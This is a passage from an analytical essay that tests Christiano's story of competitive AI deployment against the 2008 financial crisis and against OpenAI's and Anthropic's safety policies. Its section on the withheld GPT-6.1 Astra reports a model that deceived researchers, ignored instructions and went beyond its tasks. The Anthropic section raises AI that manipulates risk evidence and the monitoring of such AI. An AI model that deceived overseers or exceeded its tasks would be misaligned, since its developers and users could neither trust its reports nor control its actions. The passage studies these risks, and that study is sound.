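The evidence that competition kept the banks taking risks is more mixed. In mid-2007 Chuck Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, said that while the music was playing, "you've got to get up and dance." In 2010 he told the Commission that Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees if it had pulled back, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup’s Chuck Prince Confirms That Risky Behavior Drives Out Prudent* (2010).

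Prince's explanation is close to the reason countries in the 2021 story give for not stopping alone. But his remark about dancing concerned loans for private-equity buyouts, not mortgage securities. When the Commission asked about mortgage securities, Prince, who had been Citigroup's chief executive, answered that a position worth billions of dollars in highly rated ones would "not in any way have excited my attention." Fear of rivals can't explain why he kept a risk he hadn't noticed. His explanation for the buyout loans is also a stated motive, and he gave it after the losses, when it helped him to say he had had little choice.

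The rating agencies are a better example of competitive pressure. The firms that created mortgage securities paid for the ratings, so a strict agency risked losing business to a more generous one. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, covers Moody's and S&P. Its findings include competitive pressures, such as the drive for market share, and models built on inadequate data. The Commission also blamed Moody's drive for market share and its lack of resources despite record profits.

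The Commission concluded that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large companies the government had created to support the mortgage market, "followed rather than led Wall Street" into risky loans. They relaxed their standards partly to regain market share, but also to meet investors' expectations of growth and secure generous pay for their executives and employees.

The main difficulty in attributing the crisis to competition is how people were paid. Many people in the industry, from mortgage brokers to executives, earned more by closing a deal quickly and lost little if it failed later. They would have had a reason to close the deal even without competitors. Each firm in the chain also expected to pass the risk on to the next. Much of the evidence therefore doesn't show whether firms took risks because they feared falling behind or because the risks paid well.

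One way to tell whether firms took risks because of competition or because they wanted to is to look at how they reacted to rules that would also have bound their rivals. A bank that took risks only because its rivals did should have welcomed such rules, since it could then have been careful without losing business. The financial industry instead spent heavily on lobbying and helped weaken the rules, arguing that regulation would stifle innovation. This suggests that many firms wanted the freedom to take the risks. The evidence is imperfect because domestic rules don't bind foreign competitors, and American banks had argued that they needed wider powers to compete with European and Asian ones.

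The Commission also noted that many firms and individuals did not take part in the worst excesses. Competition lowered standards at some important firms, but it didn't force everyone to lend recklessly. The financial crisis therefore supports a weaker claim than Christiano's premise that AI is "obligatory if you want to remain competitive".

### Regulators who had the power to act

The regulators in Christiano's 2021 story keep cities safe from drones and constantly update their rules. Financial regulators did much worse before the 2008 crisis. The Federal Reserve did not set prudent standards for mortgage lending, though the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that it was the only body with the power to do so. The Securities and Exchange Commission could have made the big investment banks hold more capital, but did not. Regulators kept rating institutions as safe and sound, and often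 downgraded them only just before they collapsed.

Competition did affect regulation. The government let financial firms choose among supervisors, which the Commission described as "a race to the weakest supervisor." In the version of Critch's Production Web that includes banks and governments, countries with loose rules attract companies in the same way. A 2000 US law also stopped federal and state governments from regulating over-the-counter derivatives, private contracts that firms used to insure against defaults or bet on them. AIG sold huge amounts of this protection, and nobody required it to set aside money for claims.

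When officials finally wanted to act, they lacked information about derivatives and much short-term lending. They thought that risk had spread through the financial system when it had become concentrated in a few firms. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how exposed Lehman was through its derivatives contracts.

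This contradicts the story's picture of competent regulation. It is closer to Christiano's own expectation that institutions would break down earlier and respond badly to fairly obvious problems.

### Where the likeness ends

The biggest difference from the 2021 story is that people could have understood the mortgage securities if they had looked. An analyst could read a loan file and see that the borrower had no proof of income. The Commission called the crisis avoidable and blamed human action and inaction, rather than "computer models gone haywire." In the story, people take a factory apart and still can't tell what it is for. The crisis is therefore evidence of how people behave when examining a product is possible but inconvenient, but not of what they would do if examination were useless.

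Some of the warnings were also plain. Executives at Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, recognised that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences." Less than a year later, they noted that some could lead to a financial and reputational catastrophe for the firm, but they kept making the loans. People in Christiano's story fix every problem that anyone can explain to them, so they would have stopped.

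The problems with the mortgages also came to light without anyone having to disclose them. Firms could disguise their debts in their reports to investors, but they couldn't supply the money once borrowers stopped paying. About four million families lost their homes to foreclosure, and the government spent enormous sums to prevent a wider collapse, but people could still see that the system had failed and intervene. The securities had no aims of their own and couldn't stop anyone from investigating them.

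### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

AI companies have written down how their rivals' conduct would affect their precautions. They did so before there was any disaster to explain, which avoids one weakness of Prince's testimony. But the documents show only what a company is prepared to do, which may differ from what it does.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI tracks whether its models could contribute to such harm through biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promised to deploy High models only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and to halt further development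 of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A clause headed "Marginal risk" lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

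The reasoning is that one more dangerous system adds less risk when a similar one is already available. In the two-country game, this is the case where a second deployment hardly raises the chance of catastrophe. The argument is more convincing for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who wants help with a weapon can already use the rival's unprotected model, so a second source may make little difference. But a misaligned model that acts on its own adds danger however many others are in use.

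If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 50%, the condition that OpenAI remain more protective would allow it to go down to 51%. The condition about overall risk might require much more, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If every developer followed the same clause, none could undercut another, so a decline would have to begin with a developer that followed no such rule. The others could then lower their safeguards towards that developer's level.

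Rivals can also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When the company's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other developers' models. The passage describing this doesn't include the three conditions attached to the exception.

OpenAI says the conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." The clause shows that the company foresaw pressure to weaken its safeguards and wanted room to respond. It only permits a reduction, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has ever lowered a safeguard because of a rival. The clause is consistent with Christiano's story, but also with a more hopeful reading in which public conditions keep any reduction small. When OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate document on its legal obligations in May 2026, it said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its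 approach to the most serious risks.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic changed its policy more openly. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out levels of protection that grew stricter as models became more capable. The third level, ASL-3, included security meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing a model. If a model in training became capable enough to need this security, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard." The company expected to rarely need its strongest restrictions, such as withdrawing or deleting a model.

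Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 2026 separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations. "Highly capable" here means roughly that the model could compress two years of recent AI progress into one.

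| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
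| A competitor is close behind or ahead and can't show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one in Christiano's story. The second row resembles the assurance version of the two-country game, since Anthropic will hold back if it has strong evidence that the others are too. That evidence has to cover every competitor with such a model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

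Anthropic later softened the last row. In an April revision, it added that it might consider pausing in other circumstances, a change it described as mostly a clarification. By July 2026, Anthropic had written in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the table doesn't cover, though this wording doesn't oblige it to pause.

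### Anthropic's reasons and its conduct

Anthropic's main argument in the February policy was that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." The company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement that appears in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

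Anthropic (2026) explained the new policy more fully in the accompanying announcement, and some of its reasons had little to do with rivals. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the tests weren't good enough to show that they were dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models became available before such studies could finish.

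A company without competitors would have the same trouble interpreting its tests, but it could wait for the trial to end before building the next model. This supports the story's claim that human understanding falls behind when the technology moves quickly. The people in the story eventually lose the ability to understand the systems at all, while Anthropic's researchers can't yet get answers fast enough.

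Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest security requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. That obstacle doesn't depend on rivals either, but under a strict pause commitment, a company that couldn't meet the requirement would have to stop, which would hurt it more if its rivals carried on.

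These are stated motives. The argument that the world is safer if Anthropic keeps building may be sincere, but building would also be good for the company's business, so it's impossible to tell from the policy change alone whether safety or commercial interest motivated it.

Anthropic's conduct gives somewhat better evidence. In May 2025, it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place even though it wasn't certain that its models required them, and it later said it had done so at a reasonable cost. It then removed the stricter commitment before competition had forced a choice, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen." Anthropic therefore accepted a precaution it found manageable but declined to bind itself to one that might leave it far behind competitors. Governments in the story choose similarly when they adopt drone rules but won't halt AI deployment alone.

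Of the AI companies' policies, this offers the strongest support for the claim that fear of falling behind discourages companies from stopping unilaterally. But it is evidence about a promise, and doesn't show what Anthropic would do if it found a clear danger in one of its own models.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the change the most significant update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy so far. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless. He thinks attributing the change to competitive pressure is oversimplified but not wrong.

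Competition has also spread some precautions. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of "race to the top". This imitation is consistent with Christiano's story, in which everyone already adopts safety measures that cost little. Companies copying a rival's expensive pause would be a stronger counterexample.

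### Who checks the company's claims

Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When a model reaches the "highly capable" threshold, outside experts must review the report. Anthropic removes only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights before giving them the report. It asks them to publish comments within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is and where they disagree. In February, Anthropic said its models didn't yet require such a review, but that it was already testing the process.

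This makes it easier for rivals and governments to learn whether a company is being careful. But the reviewers start from a report the company wrote about itself, and the company proposes who they should be. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review. Since July, different reviewers have been allowed to read different parts of the report, so no single outsider has to see all of it.

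Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development inside the company and "use AI to analyze them" for security threats and for worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. This resembles the use of machine auditors in Christiano's story, though people at Anthropic can still read the records themselves.

Anthropic warns that AI systems might one day do much of the research behind a risk assessment while also being good at deception. People in Christiano's 2021 story fail to solve this problem. Anthropic says developers in that situation should consider the possibility that AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

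### A model that OpenAI withheld

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises press reports that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks it had been given.

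OpenAI held back a model that it expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, while it was releasing others very quickly. This contradicts a simple version of the competitive argument, in which a company must release every improvement it makes.

OpenAI's response is weaker evidence against Christiano's version. People in the 2021 story have also stopped using AI systems that visibly betray their owners, but they can't recognize the faults that remain. OpenAI found the misbehavior in testing, so it had something definite to act on. The harder case would be a model that passed every test but that nobody understood well enough to trust.

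OpenAI also had less to lose than a country that halts its economy. It gave up one planned product but still had new ones to sell, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Withholding every new model for a year while its competitors advanced would have been much stronger evidence that a company can resist competitive pressure.

The company said it acted for safety reasons, but a purely commercial developer might have made the same choice. Customers don't want an assistant that ignores instructions or opens applications without permission, and a company that released one could face lawsuits and lose their trust. Safety and profit motives often lead to the same decision when misbehavior is visible, but they conflict when it is hidden, as it is for most of Christiano's story.

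### Rules that bind every developer

A common rule could allow every developer to slow down without falling behind the others. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single AI company could slow development without regulators' involvement. The companies' position, as they describe it, resembles that of the frightened country in the 2021 story that can't stop alone. Neither company has tested this belief by stopping alone and measuring what it lost.

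Prince also said that his bank couldn't easily pull back, while much of his industry was resisting rules that would have made it easier. Anthropic says it wants such rules. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and judge whether those developers' arguments are adequate. It also recommends that countries use similar standards of evidence so that they don't compete by loosening them. These recommendations are what one would expect from a company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals. The evidence would be more convincing if Anthropic supported a specific law that would slow its own work, and kept supporting it once the law began to cost the company money.

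Governments have so far made the most progress on disclosure rules. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to write and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a plan costs a developer far less than pausing, so these laws are the kind of regulation governments in Christiano's story readily adopt. The laws also fit a more hopeful reading, because a government that can read the plans can more easily impose stricter rules later.

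Anthropic said in February 2026 that national policy had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, with little federal progress on safety in the United States. If that description is right, it supports the story's account of why governments hesitate to slow AI down. But Anthropic was explaining why it had weakened its own commitment, and government inaction was part of the explanation. The financial crisis is another reason for caution. Regulators then had many powers they chose not to use, and the Commission blamed a lack of political will, a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves, and pressure from the industry. A government may fail to restrain a technology for the same reasons, without fearing a foreign rival.
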